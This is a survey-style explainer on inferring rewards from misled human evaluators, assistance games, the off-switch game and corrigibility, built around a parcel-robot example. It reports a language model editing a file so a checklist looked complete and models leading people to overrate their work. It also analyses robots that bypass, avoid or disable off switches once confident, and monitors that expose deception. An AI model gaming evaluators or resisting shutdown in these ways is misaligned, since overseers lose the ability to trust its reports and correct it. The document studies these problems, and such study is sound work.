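Nobody knows an evaluator's belief matrix exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the matrix causes at most a proportional error in the inferred return. How small the matrix error has to be depends on how much the evaluator's observations reveal.

In the parcel example, the learner multiplies the grass penalty by the probability that the owner assigns to the lawn route. If the true probability is 0.2 and the learner assumes 0.25, it infers a penalty of 4.8 instead of 6 and still takes the path. It would cross the lawn only if it assumed a probability above 0.4, which would bring the inferred penalty below 3. But if the owner assigns the lawn route a probability of only 0.02, the grass hardly affects her answers. If the learner then assumes 0.05, it infers a penalty of 2.4 and wrongly crosses the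 lawn. If she never suspects that the lawn route was taken, her answers contain no information about the grass penalty.

The matrix also doesn't describe realistically how people think, because a real task has far too many possible courses of events for anyone to give each one a probability. Lang and colleagues suggest instead modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to them.

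### Beliefs about features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this suggestion. Its model has a list of features, such as minutes and damage to the grass, and a weight for how much the person values each one. It also specifies how strongly each feature is present in each trajectory, and how strongly the person believes it is present after each observation. The true return is calculated from the real strengths, while the person's feedback is based on the believed ones. If a 2-minute delivery has a strength of 2 for minutes and an expected strength of 1.2 for damage, it is worth −3.2 to the owner, as before.

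This model can also represent an evaluator who sees everything but doesn't understand it. In one of their examples, a person judges computer code on four features: security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and whether it works. She sees four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. The weight on security flaws could then be anything, including a large positive number, so a learner might reward flaws. Adding a fifth piece with a security flaw she notices removes the ambiguity, even though she still misses the first one.

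In general, the ambiguity vanishes if the features of every possible trajectory are a weighted combination of the features that the human believes she has seen. She can misjudge some cases, but she has to notice each kind of problem at least some of the time. For the parcel robot, one delivery that the owner watches from the garden may be more informative than many that she judges by the clock. Prior knowledge can also resolve ambiguity. If the designer knows that two features have opposite weights, learning one weight gives the other.

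Specifying an evaluator's features and beliefs exactly is still impractical, but Lang and Forré show that a substitute model is enough if it can express every combination of returns and feedback that the evaluator's true model can, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They propose building one from a large neural network. The network's internal representation of a full trajectory would replace the features, and its representation of what the evaluator saw would replace her beliefs. A designer would fit the weights to her feedback using only what she saw, then apply them to full trajectories.

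The hard part is making the network miss what the evaluator missed. If she never saw some information, hiding it from the network may be enough. But if she saw the code and could not spot a flaw in it, a capable network might spot the flaw and wrongly infer that she approved of it. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the network to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They present both ideas as speculative and did not test them.

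### Evaluators misled in practice

This problem appeared in experiments before there was a theory of it. Lang and Forré recount an experiment from 2017 in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only moved in front of the ball, and the evaluators rewarded it because it seemed to be holding the ball. Work from 2024 found similar effects with language models. In one case, a model edited a file to make a checklist look complete to a simulated evaluator. In another, trained models led people with limited time or expertise to overrate the models' programs and answers to questions.

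These results are what we would expect from deceptive inflation, and they show that it can occur without an elaborate environment. They do not include measurements of what the evaluators believed, so we cannot tell from them whether a correct model of those beliefs would have recovered what the evaluators wanted.

More recent work tries to avoid specifying beliefs. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, argue that hand-written belief models do not carry over to open-ended language tasks. They add a monitor, a second model that sees the whole interaction and is rewarded for exposing deception. A fixed verifier checks each accusation, and the agent is penalized if the verifier upholds it.

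They prove that the agent will behave honestly in equilibrium if the verifier is perfect, the penalty outweighs what the agent gains from misleading the evaluator, and some honest policy is optimal. For the parcel robot, a penalty of more than 1.8 for each concealed crossing would be enough. An imperfect verifier also works if its errors are small enough and the penalty is large enough. In their experiments with small language models, the method reduced deception in role-playing and increased the number of search and shopping tasks completed without deception. The method relies on a monitor that has access to what the evaluator misses, so it cannot help when nobody recorded the relevant events.

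### Finding out what the evaluator missed

The designer can test for this problem by showing the owner a random sample of deliveries twice, first with only the arrival times and then with full recordings. If she prefers the 2-minute delivery at first, but prefers the one that kept to the path once she has seen what happened to the lawn, the learner has been fitting how good deliveries look to her rather than how good they are. The sample has to come from the current robot, because training shifts its behaviour towards whatever the owner overlooks.

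It also helps to ask her what she thinks happened before showing her the recording. If she says that one in five of the 2-minute deliveries crossed the lawn, and the recordings show that nearly all of them did, her mistaken estimate explains her answers. Her guesses also give an estimate of the belief matrix.

Full recordings take longer to judge, so a designer may have to combine a few judgements of full recordings with many judgements of partial ones. Full recordings help most where different events look alike in the partial view, as with the lawn and the alley. A designer could also let the evaluator ask the AI system what happened, but this works only if the system answers truthfully, and Lang and colleagues describe getting a model to report what it knows as an unsolved problem. Their analysis also assumes that the observations depend only on the state of the world, so it doesn't cover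 an assistant that changes what the human sees by reporting on its own work.

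## When the human and the AI act together: assistance games

An assistance game treats the human and the AI system as two players in one decision problem, so a single calculation covers both what the system learns and what it does. For example, a robot that helps its owner with errands can ask her a question, leave a choice to her, or start while she is busy and ask later. None of this is possible in a model where the learner first collects its feedback and then acts on it.

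### What the game consists of

In their 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn an MDP with states s and discount factor γ into a game with:

- two sets of actions, one for the human and one for the robot
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), which depend on both players' actions
- a set Θ of possible goals θ, where only the human sees which one is true
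- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which both players share
- a prior P₀(s₀, θ) over starting states and goals, which both players know

At each step both players see the state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. The robot does not observe the reward, so it has to learn about θ from the human's actions. For the parcel robot, θ is either S or L.

In an assistance game, the robot's objective is always to maximise the human's reward. Learning makes the robot better at this but doesn't change the objective. If the robot instead adopted the person's reward function as its own, then after watching them make coffee every morning, it would try to get coffee for itself. Neither player gets a separate reward for teaching or learning. They do both when it increases their shared return.

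A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected return. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot's policy in an optimal pair needs to depend only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. They point out that the optimal pair represents the best the players could do if they agreed on their policies before the human saw her goal. In practice, the human has made no such agreement, so the robot still has to guess how she will act.

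Computing the pair is hard, and Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) note in *AssistanceZero* that earlier work had explored assistance games only in simple settings. Other researchers have changed the game itself. Chan and colleagues developed the bandit version. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study repeated play and compare the players' total reward with that of the best joint policies in hindsight.

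### What a question is worth

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) shows that learning a reward first and acting on it afterwards is a restricted assistance game. The human only communicates during the first phase, and the robot acts without her in the second. The robot will learn nothing more in the second phase, so its best option is to plan with the average reward under its belief. For the parcel robot at even odds, that returns −5.

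Knowing the goal would raise this to −3.5, so asking the owner is worthwhile if the question costs less than 1.5. In general, if p is the probability of S, a reliable answer raises the expected return by

3 × min(p, 1 − p)

The value of asking is largest at even odds. Once the robot has seen the owner cross the lawn and assigns S a probability of 0.953, the answer is worth only 0.14, or about 8 seconds. If the goal will stay the same for 20 deliveries, the answer is worth 20 times as much, so asking is still worthwhile even if it takes 2 minutes. Unreliable answers are worth less. At even odds, the value of asking falls from 1.5 to 1.2 if the owner gives the wrong answer one time in ten.

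The timing matters too. Suppose the robot needs four minutes to load the parcel, and the owner is on the phone for exactly that long. A robot that has to finish learning before it acts would wait for her and then load. Not counting the loading time, it would average −7.5, so it would do better not to ask at all. An assistant loads the parcel while she talks, asks at the door and averages −3.5.

An assistant also has no reason to ask which of two goals is correct when mistaking one for the other would do no harm, such as whether the penalty for the lawn is 6 or 7. A system designed to reduce its uncertainty about the reward might well ask.

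The assistant can also learn by changing the owner's situation. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Buening et al., 2022) studies a learner whose partner knows the learner's policy and responds to it as well as she can. The paper shows that the learner can learn the shared reward efficiently when its policy has a large enough effect on state transitions.

Suppose the robot usually clears the leaves from the path before the owner carries a parcel. If she never makes mistakes and takes the 5-minute path, her penalty for crossing the lawn must be above 3. If the robot leaves some of the leaves, so that the path takes 7 minutes, and she still takes it, the penalty is above 5. If it leaves more, so that the path takes 9 minutes, and she crosses the lawn instead, the penalty is below 7. By leaving leaves on the path, the robot has created its own second and third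 environments. But her lost minutes count in the reward they share, so a good assistant does this only if what it learns is worth more than the delay.

### Showing a task and teaching it

Most methods for learning from demonstrations assume that the person does the task as well as she can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that doing so is not always her best policy when a robot is learning from her, even if the robot's learning method makes that assumption.

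In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so someone maximizing the value of her own output makes two staples. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, a robot that expects her to maximize the value of her own output concludes that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own output is worth 0.02 less, but the robot's is worth 4.1 more. In the optimal pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554, whereas someone who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

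The researchers tested this in a simulated navigation task. A human steered a robot around a grid for half of the available time, and the robot then continued alone from a random position. The robot inferred the reward using a standard IRL method, which assumes the human is trying to collect reward. The simulated human either collected as much reward as possible or followed an approximate teaching policy, which also tried to show the robot the mix of features it should later collect. The human who only collected reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. In the paper's illustrated example, the human who taught visited both good areas.

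Across 500 random reward functions, teaching led to significantly lower regret, with either 3 or 10 features (p < 0.0001). Regret was lowest when the robot expected a moderately reliable human. If the robot expects a perfect human, many reward functions predict the same trajectory, so a teacher cannot show it which one she has. The experiment shows how much a good teacher could achieve, but it does not test whether people teach this way.

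### A robot that expects to be taught

In that experiment, the human adapted to teach the robot, but the robot did not take this into account. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, July 2026) studies what happens when the robot does.

In one example, a human and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure. Two blocks are already stacked. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block −1. The human places the next block and the robot places the last.

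Someone who builds as if she were alone must put her block at the side if she wants A. If she wants B, both positions are equally good, so she picks each half the time. A robot that assumes she builds this way, and that starts with a probability b for A, reaches the following belief when it sees a block at the side:

P(A | side) = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

A prior of 0.2 rises only to 1/3. Trusting the human more would not raise it further, because the formula already assumes that she never makes a mistake. Whenever b is below 1/3, the posterior stays below one half, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes B. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted B. With such a prior, a human who wants A therefore has no move that achieves it.

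The ceiling disappears if the robot expects her to think about how it will respond. The reasoning starts from a slightly unreliable version of the robot that still assumes she builds alone. With b = 0.2 and a β of 1, it goes as follows:

- After a block on top, the robot is sure of B and wrongly adds another on top 12% of the time.
- After a block at the side, it is unsure, and wrongly adds another at the side 34% of the time if she wants B.
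- A human who wants B therefore expects 1.76 from putting her block on top and 1.32 from putting it at the side. The two moves were equally good when she was building alone, but now the top is better.
- A human who wants A still does best at the side.
- A robot that knows all this concludes from a block at the side that she wants A.

If the human always picks the better move, the robot's belief in A goes to 1 from any prior above 0. Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot corrigible in one step, because the human can redirect it immediately, whatever it believed before.

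The result depends on her noticing a difference of 0.44. If her β is 10, a block at the side raises the robot's belief in A from 0.2 to 0.95. If her β is 1, the same block raises that belief only to 0.31, and the robot still builds the wrong shape.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that one such round of reasoning reaches an optimal pair of policies if every goal has its own signalling actions and the human loses nothing by using them. Both conditions hold in the block game. With three goals and only two possible moves, at least two goals would have to share a signal, a case they leave for later work. They checked the theory by computing the robot's beliefs in the block game and did not test it with people.

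### When the human is not teaching

The parcel robot faces the same problem if it watches its owner walk to the shed, which takes 5 minutes by either route. If her goal is L, she takes the path. If it is S, both routes are equally good, so she may pick either, or she may cross the lawn on purpose to show that she doesn't care about the grass.

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for L, watches one walk to the shed, and then makes an ordinary delivery. Its average regret on that delivery is:

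| | Owner is not teaching | Owner is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes she acts alone | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Robot assumes she is teaching | 1.2 | 0 |

A robot that assumes she acts alone crosses the lawn whatever it sees, because it never assigns L a probability above 1/3. A robot that assumes she is teaching gets every delivery right when she is, but otherwise misreads half of the walks by owners with goal S.

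Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that this pattern is general. They call a robot literal if it assumes that the human acts as if alone, and pedagogic if it assumes that she teaches. In any game where both players share the payoff, the four combinations rank as follows, from best to worst:

1. Pedagogic robot, teaching human
2. Literal robot, teaching human
3. Literal robot, human not teaching
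4. Pedagogic robot, human not teaching

Neighbouring combinations can tie, as two do in the table. The first and last inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the human it assumes. The middle one holds because a human who teaches does at least as well with a literal robot as a human who ignores the robot. So a designer who doesn't know whether people will teach risks more by assuming that they will.

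Milli and Dragan then used an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or took away 2 points. One group played only for their own points. The other group knew that a learner would watch them and that the learner's points would add to their bonus. People in this second group often visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles.

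As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot guessed the right reward slightly more often than the pedagogic robot did, although the difference was not significant. The pedagogic robot had done better in simulations where people followed the teaching model exactly.

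One reason is that not everyone in the teaching group taught. The teaching model fitted only 70% of them better than the literal model did. In simulations with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still ahead, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified. Similarly, if 70% of owners in the parcel example teach, the robot that expects teaching has a regret of 0.36, compared with 0.6 for the robot that doesn't. That advantage is theoretical and might not hold with real people.

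The obvious fix is to give the robot a model in which some people teach and others don't. This model predicted the demonstrations much better, but the robot's guesses about the goal did not improve. Milli and Dragan show that a model that predicts behaviour better can be worse at inferring goals. This can happen when its predictions improve for behaviour that already identifies the goal but get worse for ambiguous behaviour.

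Lazarski and Fisac reply that a robot that expects teaching responds more strongly to what people do, however accurate its model is. This gives people more control over the outcome and counteracts the overconfidence of literal robots. The shed example supports them in part. An owner with goal L can always correct the robot that expects teaching but can never correct the literal robot. However, owners with goal S who are not teaching do worse as a result, and greater control does not explain why the pedagogic robot lost its advantage with real people.

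The safer assumption therefore depends on how strong the prior is and whether the owner can correct a second mistake. A designer can also test whether people teach by giving owners goal S, telling half of them that the robot is learning, and comparing how often each group takes the lawn route to the shed.

### Switching off as information

The simplest assistance game about control has a single action, which the human can stop. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the action is worth U to the human, who knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a return of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

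Suppose the path is closed, and an undelivered parcel again carries a penalty of 7. Compared with not delivering, crossing the lawn is worth 5 under goal S and −1 under goal L. At even odds, the robot can expect:

| Option | Owner makes no mistakes | Owner has β = 1 | Owner has β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announce and wait | 2.5 | 2.35 | 1.32 |

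The robot waits for a reliable owner because she will stop it only when crossing would be bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

This works only if the robot treats her decision as evidence about U. If it assumes she is equally likely to press the off switch whether or not crossing is a good idea, waiting can never beat the best alternative. Letting the robot cross is also evidence. With β = 1, it raises the probability of S from 0.5 to 0.79.

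When the owner makes mistakes, the robot has to weigh its own uncertainty against hers. For a belief about U in the shape of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U, and a correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait if it is uncertain and if her decisions follow U closely. A car taking an unaccompanied toddler to nursery should not offer an off switch, because it is fairly sure what to do and the toddler is unlikely to know better.

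If the robot is certain of U, it defers only to someone who never makes a mistake. With β = 1, the parcel robot stops deferring once its probability of L falls below about 4%.

In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the return was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched its evidence. Artificially adding doubt beyond that point made the robot less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

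Later papers generalise the off-switch game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves it for other beliefs and other kinds of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that in one reformulation the robot no longer learns the human's preferences, and restores this learning by treating her messages as signals. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) attaches a shutdown instruction to every act, which lets the robot block its own shutdown or cause it, and a good design has to avoid both. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that the robot can have new reasons not to defer when the players see different things.

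### If the robot's model is wrong

These theorems assume that the robot's belief is correct given its evidence. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens when a programmer has made an error, which is when people are most likely to need the switch.

In his example, the robot has the right reward function 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, the function has a sign error that the robot does not know about. One action is worth 2 or −50 to the human, depending on her goal, but the faulty robot values it at 2 or 54. It therefore takes the action whatever she says, even if she tells it to shut down. The faulty robot takes the action when it is worth −50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average return by 2.5. No other case earns more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

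Carey then tries some repairs:

- Hard-coding the robot to obey the command raises the average return to 0.9.
- If the robot can avoid the place where the command works, it goes around it, and the average is negative again.
- A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down whenever it can, so it is safe but useless.
- A reward for shutting down that equals what the robot would otherwise expect makes it nearly indifferent. It then avoids the switch if there is even a small benefit in doing so, such as reusing the switch's parts.

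He adds that a wrong prior would cause the same problems. Suppose the parcel robot's designer never thought of the grass, so L has a prior of zero. When the owner presses the switch, the robot can explain this only as a slip. With β = 1, it expects such slips to lose it 0.03 per trip, so it expects to do better by bypassing her.

Checking the robot's model against the human's behaviour may not help. In a 2017 proposal by Milli and colleagues, the robot obeys at first and trusts its own model only if the model predicts the human's orders well. Carey describes a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one. It predicts the human's orders perfectly, so it passes this check, and then performs the bad action every time.

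The 10% error rate is an assumption, so the example doesn't show how often such failures would happen. A robot that allowed for a sign error in its own reward would again have a reason to listen. Carey replies that the robot would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. He prefers a small shutdown module whose code people can verify, in a system with no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a system is feasible but does not construct one.

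### When the robot has nothing left to learn

A related objection is that even a robot that starts out uncertain has less reason to defer as it learns, because its uncertainty shrinks. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the dispute over this between MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, and CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley.

The parcel robot reaches this point after seeing its owner choose the lawn over the path twice. After the first time, it assigns L a probability of 4.7% and still narrowly prefers to wait for her. After the second, the probability falls to 0.25% and the robot prefers to disable the switch.

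It may also disable the switch while it is still uncertain, if it has another way to learn. Suppose it can learn the owner's goal for certain by reading her gardening diary, which takes six seconds. Disabling the switch, reading the diary and then deciding is worth 2.4, compared with 2.35 for waiting for an owner with β = 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game, which makes the human the only source of information.

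If the robot's settled belief is right, this does no harm, because anyone who pressed the switch would be making a mistake. But the designer wants the switch for cases where the belief is wrong. If the owner has some third goal, such as keeping the robot away from a guest asleep on the grass, the robot will treat her pressing the switch as a mistake. The objection is therefore strongest when combined with Carey's.

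No amount of feedback can separate some goals, so the robot may remain uncertain about which one the human has. This uncertainty gives the robot no reason to wait for the human's decision, because the decision cannot reduce it. The robot will instead act on the average of the goals that remain.

A more promising reply is that the human may know facts about the world that the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with exactly the right goal could still choose a disastrous action because it lacks one fact. For example, suppose the owner has just reseeded the lawn. If the robot knows that it might have missed this, it has a reason to wait even when it is certain of her goal.

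Other work tries to secure shutdown without relying on uncertainty about the goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent a small set of specified utilities and proves that they make it corrigible in an adapted off-switch game. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses Thornley's proposal for agents with no preference between longer and shorter runs. Such agents would not need to be uncertain about their objective. The paper also conjectures that AI systems will usually have settled goals, but acknowledges rival views, including Christiano's view that training which rewards deference could make deference stable.

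A designer can test how much her robot's willingness to be switched off depends on its uncertainty about its owner's goals. She simulates owners whose goals are missing from the robot's list of candidates, lets the robot learn from them for a while, and then has them press the off switch. If the robot is more likely to bypass them the longer it has been learning, she needs a switch that works regardless of what the robot believes.

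## Solving an assistance game and measuring whether it helps

Computing the best behaviour in an assistance game takes so much work that researchers long studied only games with a handful of possible goals. The amount of work depends on what the designer already knows about the two players.

*A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) gives a common description of assistive software, from mouse pointers that adjust their speed to language tutors that choose the next word to practise. It models the user and the assistant as players in a partially observable stochastic game, where each has its own observations, actions and rewards. An assistance game is the special case in which both have the same reward. The paper allows different rewards because an assistant might, for example, have to make up for a user's preference for short-term gains.

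Solving such a game in general is intractable, so designers simplify it by assuming that they know one or both policies:

| | Assistant's policy known | Assistant's policy unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **User's policy known** | Simulate the two together and measure the result | Design an assistant (MDP or POMDP) |
| **User's policy unknown** | Predict how a user will behave (MDP or POMDP) | Find both policies at once (the full game) |

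### When the human's policy is fixed

If the designer knows how the human acts under each goal, the game becomes a hidden-goal MDP, in which only the assistant makes decisions. Fern and colleagues proved that choosing the best action in this one-player problem is still PSPACE-complete, even if the transitions are deterministic. It is therefore as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but unlimited time, and computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for all such problems.

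Fixing the policy also assumes that the human will not adapt to the assistant. Suppose the owner learns to shut the garden gate whenever the robot sets off. The robot then takes the path on every delivery and its record looks perfect, but it would cross the lawn if she left the gate open. Gori and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem, in which the assistant may get the reward for work the user is doing.

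### When both policies are unknown

The two-player game also reduces to a POMDP, but one whose agent is an imaginary coordinator. The coordinator sees everything that both players see, but not the goal. At each step, it gives the robot an action and the human a rule listing one action for each possible goal. The human looks up her real goal in the rule and takes the action listed for it.

This takes a lot of computation because there can be so many rules. With two goals and two routes there are four possible rules, such as "lawn if S, path if L". With ten goals and five human actions there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, and the coordinator has to consider each one paired with every robot action.

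Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update for Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that the human knows her goal to avoid searching through the rules. Once the robot has a plan for responding to each of her actions, she can find her best action for one goal without considering what she would do under another. With ten goals and five actions, that takes 50 evaluations for each robot plan instead of 9.8 million. The answer is still optimal, and the method also works for a human who chooses with Boltzmann noise. But the number of robot plans remains large, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes the calculation as still too slow to do while the robot is helping someone.

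The one-round method in that paper is much faster. Its running time is proportional to the number of goals times the numbers of human and robot actions, so a game with ten goals and five actions per player takes about 250 steps. For perfectly rational players, the result is exact if every goal has its own signals and using them doesn't reduce the reward, as in the block-building game. The algorithm checks both conditions and reports failure if either does not hold. If both hold, the solution is optimal, because no pair of policies can do better than one in which the robot already knows the goal.

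The method also needs the human to imagine a robot that sometimes makes mistakes. In the block-building game, she gains 0.44 from signalling clearly if she imagines a robot with β = 1, but only 0.07 if she imagines one with β = 5. If she imagines a perfect robot, she gains nothing, so she has no reason to prefer the clear signal.

The need for a separate signal for every goal rules out most tasks in which a person reveals what she wants bit by bit.

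### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Laidlaw and colleagues built such a task in a version of Minecraft. A human and an assistant build a house together in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each of which can hold one of ten block types, including air. Only the human sees the plan. Placing or removing a block earns 1 point if correct and loses 1 point if incorrect. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. There are also over 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any moment.

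They first fixed the human's policy and trained an assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. PPO had worked for Chan and colleagues in their much smaller bandit game, but it failed in Minecraft. The assistant didn't know the plan and mostly placed the wrong blocks at first, so it learned to build almost nothing. The reward was also noisy because it depended on the human's actions as well as the assistant's.

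Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous. The assistant might learn to stop the human from building so that it could place more blocks itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and chess by searching through possible sequences of moves. That search needs to know what each move leads to and how good it is. In an assistance game, the next state depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on a plan that the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore trains one neural network to make four predictions from the history of the game:

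- which actions are promising
- how much reward will follow
- which block belongs at each location
- what the human will do next

The search uses the network's predictions of human actions to simulate the human, and its predictions about plans to estimate rewards. After each batch of games, the network learns to imitate the actions the search chose and to predict the rewards, plans and human actions from those games. An extra term in the training objective keeps its predictions about plans from drifting towards the houses it saw most recently.

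Predicting each location separately makes the belief manageable because it takes 11,000 probabilities instead of 10⁴⁰⁰. These probabilities cannot represent the constraint that two walls must match, but the network can revise its predictions for both walls after the human places a block in one of them.

The table shows the results on houses that the assistants had not seen in training, with a simulated human:

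| | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Basic PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so its advantage over PPO did not come from extra computation during the game. The search had helped to train a good policy.

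### Choosing a simulated builder

All of this depends on the simulated human, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight ways to model a human player. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them with help from an experienced player.

Two of the models learned to maximise reward without using the recordings. Three learned to imitate people, one from the sessions with help, one from the sessions without it, and one from both. The other three each combined one of these imitators with a search for actions that earn reward. In the table, a lower prediction error means that a model better predicted the actions of real people building alone. The imitators in the table learned from all the sessions.

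| Simulated human | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward maximiser (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitator | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitator with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward maximisers built much faster than people do and predicted people's actions badly. The imitator predicted single actions best, but its small errors added up, so it finished too little of the house. Adding search to the imitator brought its speed close to that of real people with almost no loss in prediction accuracy.

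The imitators also predicted people's actions better when given the game's history instead of only the current state. Laidlaw and colleagues note that using the history lets one model represent builders of different skill levels.

They then trained an assistant with each simulated human and tested it with the others. The assistants trained with a simulated human that combined imitation with search generally did best. Testing an assistant with human models it didn't train on is a useful check for any designer, because an assistant that works only with the model it trained on has probably learned that model's quirks.

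### Whether the assistant helped

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained like current commercial ones. The first resembles code-completion software. It was trained on 10,000 simulated sessions, with the plans removed, to predict what a human would do next, and it acted only when it was confident. The second started from the same network and was then trained to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the recordings. This step is supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes before RLHF.

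The best simulated human needed 245 building actions when working alone, 240 with the first assistant, 241 with the second and 179 with AssistanceZero. AssistanceZero built 26% of the house, and the other two assistants built less than 3%.

The comparison has limits. The researchers tested the assistants with the same simulated human that AssistanceZero had trained with. The fine-tuned assistant learned from only the few sessions with an expert helper, though the researchers tried 540 combinations of settings to get the best results from them. They did not test full RLHF, which would have required people to judge single actions out of context, such as whether the assistant should move left or up.

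The test with real people is therefore more persuasive. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice build, they worked alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of the fine-tuned assistant at 1.7, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the expert at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the other wrong ones.

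The researchers had chosen the house, so they could measure help clearly by counting correct blocks. But they did not test people who change their minds or decide what they want as they build.

Measuring only the human's effort would be misleading, because an assistant can reduce it by getting in her way. Gori and colleagues propose measuring delegation, the share of a step that the assistant performs instead of the user. A parcel robot that carries every parcel across the lawn scores 1 on delegation, even if its owner has goal L. So a designer needs to measure both how well the task went and who did the work, and compare the results with those of the human acting alone.

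### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find a good policy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove guarantees for a simpler game that the players repeat many times. In each round, the human sees her current goal and acts. The assistant sees her action but not the goal, and responds. Both then see the reward. Seeing the reward makes learning easier than in the original assistance game, where the assistant never observes it.

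They measure success by assistance regret:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned)

The best pair is the one that would have done best in hindsight, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that lowers the standard.

Suppose the owner has goal S on some days and L on others, and hangs a red or a blue flag each morning. The right route earns 1 and the wrong one 0. If the two had agreed what the flags meant, they would have earned 100 in 100 days. If they actually earn 70 while working out the meanings, the regret is 30 with α = 1. With α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, the regret is about 63 − 70 = −7.

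Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient learning algorithms for both players whose regret at α = 1 − 1/e grows no faster than about T^(3/4) over T rounds. The bound on average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code for announcing a change of plan, the regret grows only as √T, and halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

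With ten goals and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion possible pairs of policies. The algorithms avoid searching them all because the human's best response to any assistant policy is easy to find. They only need to search over the assistant's policies, each of which consists of one response to each human action. Each added response helps less when the existing ones already serve most goals, and efficient methods exist for approximately solving problems with this property.

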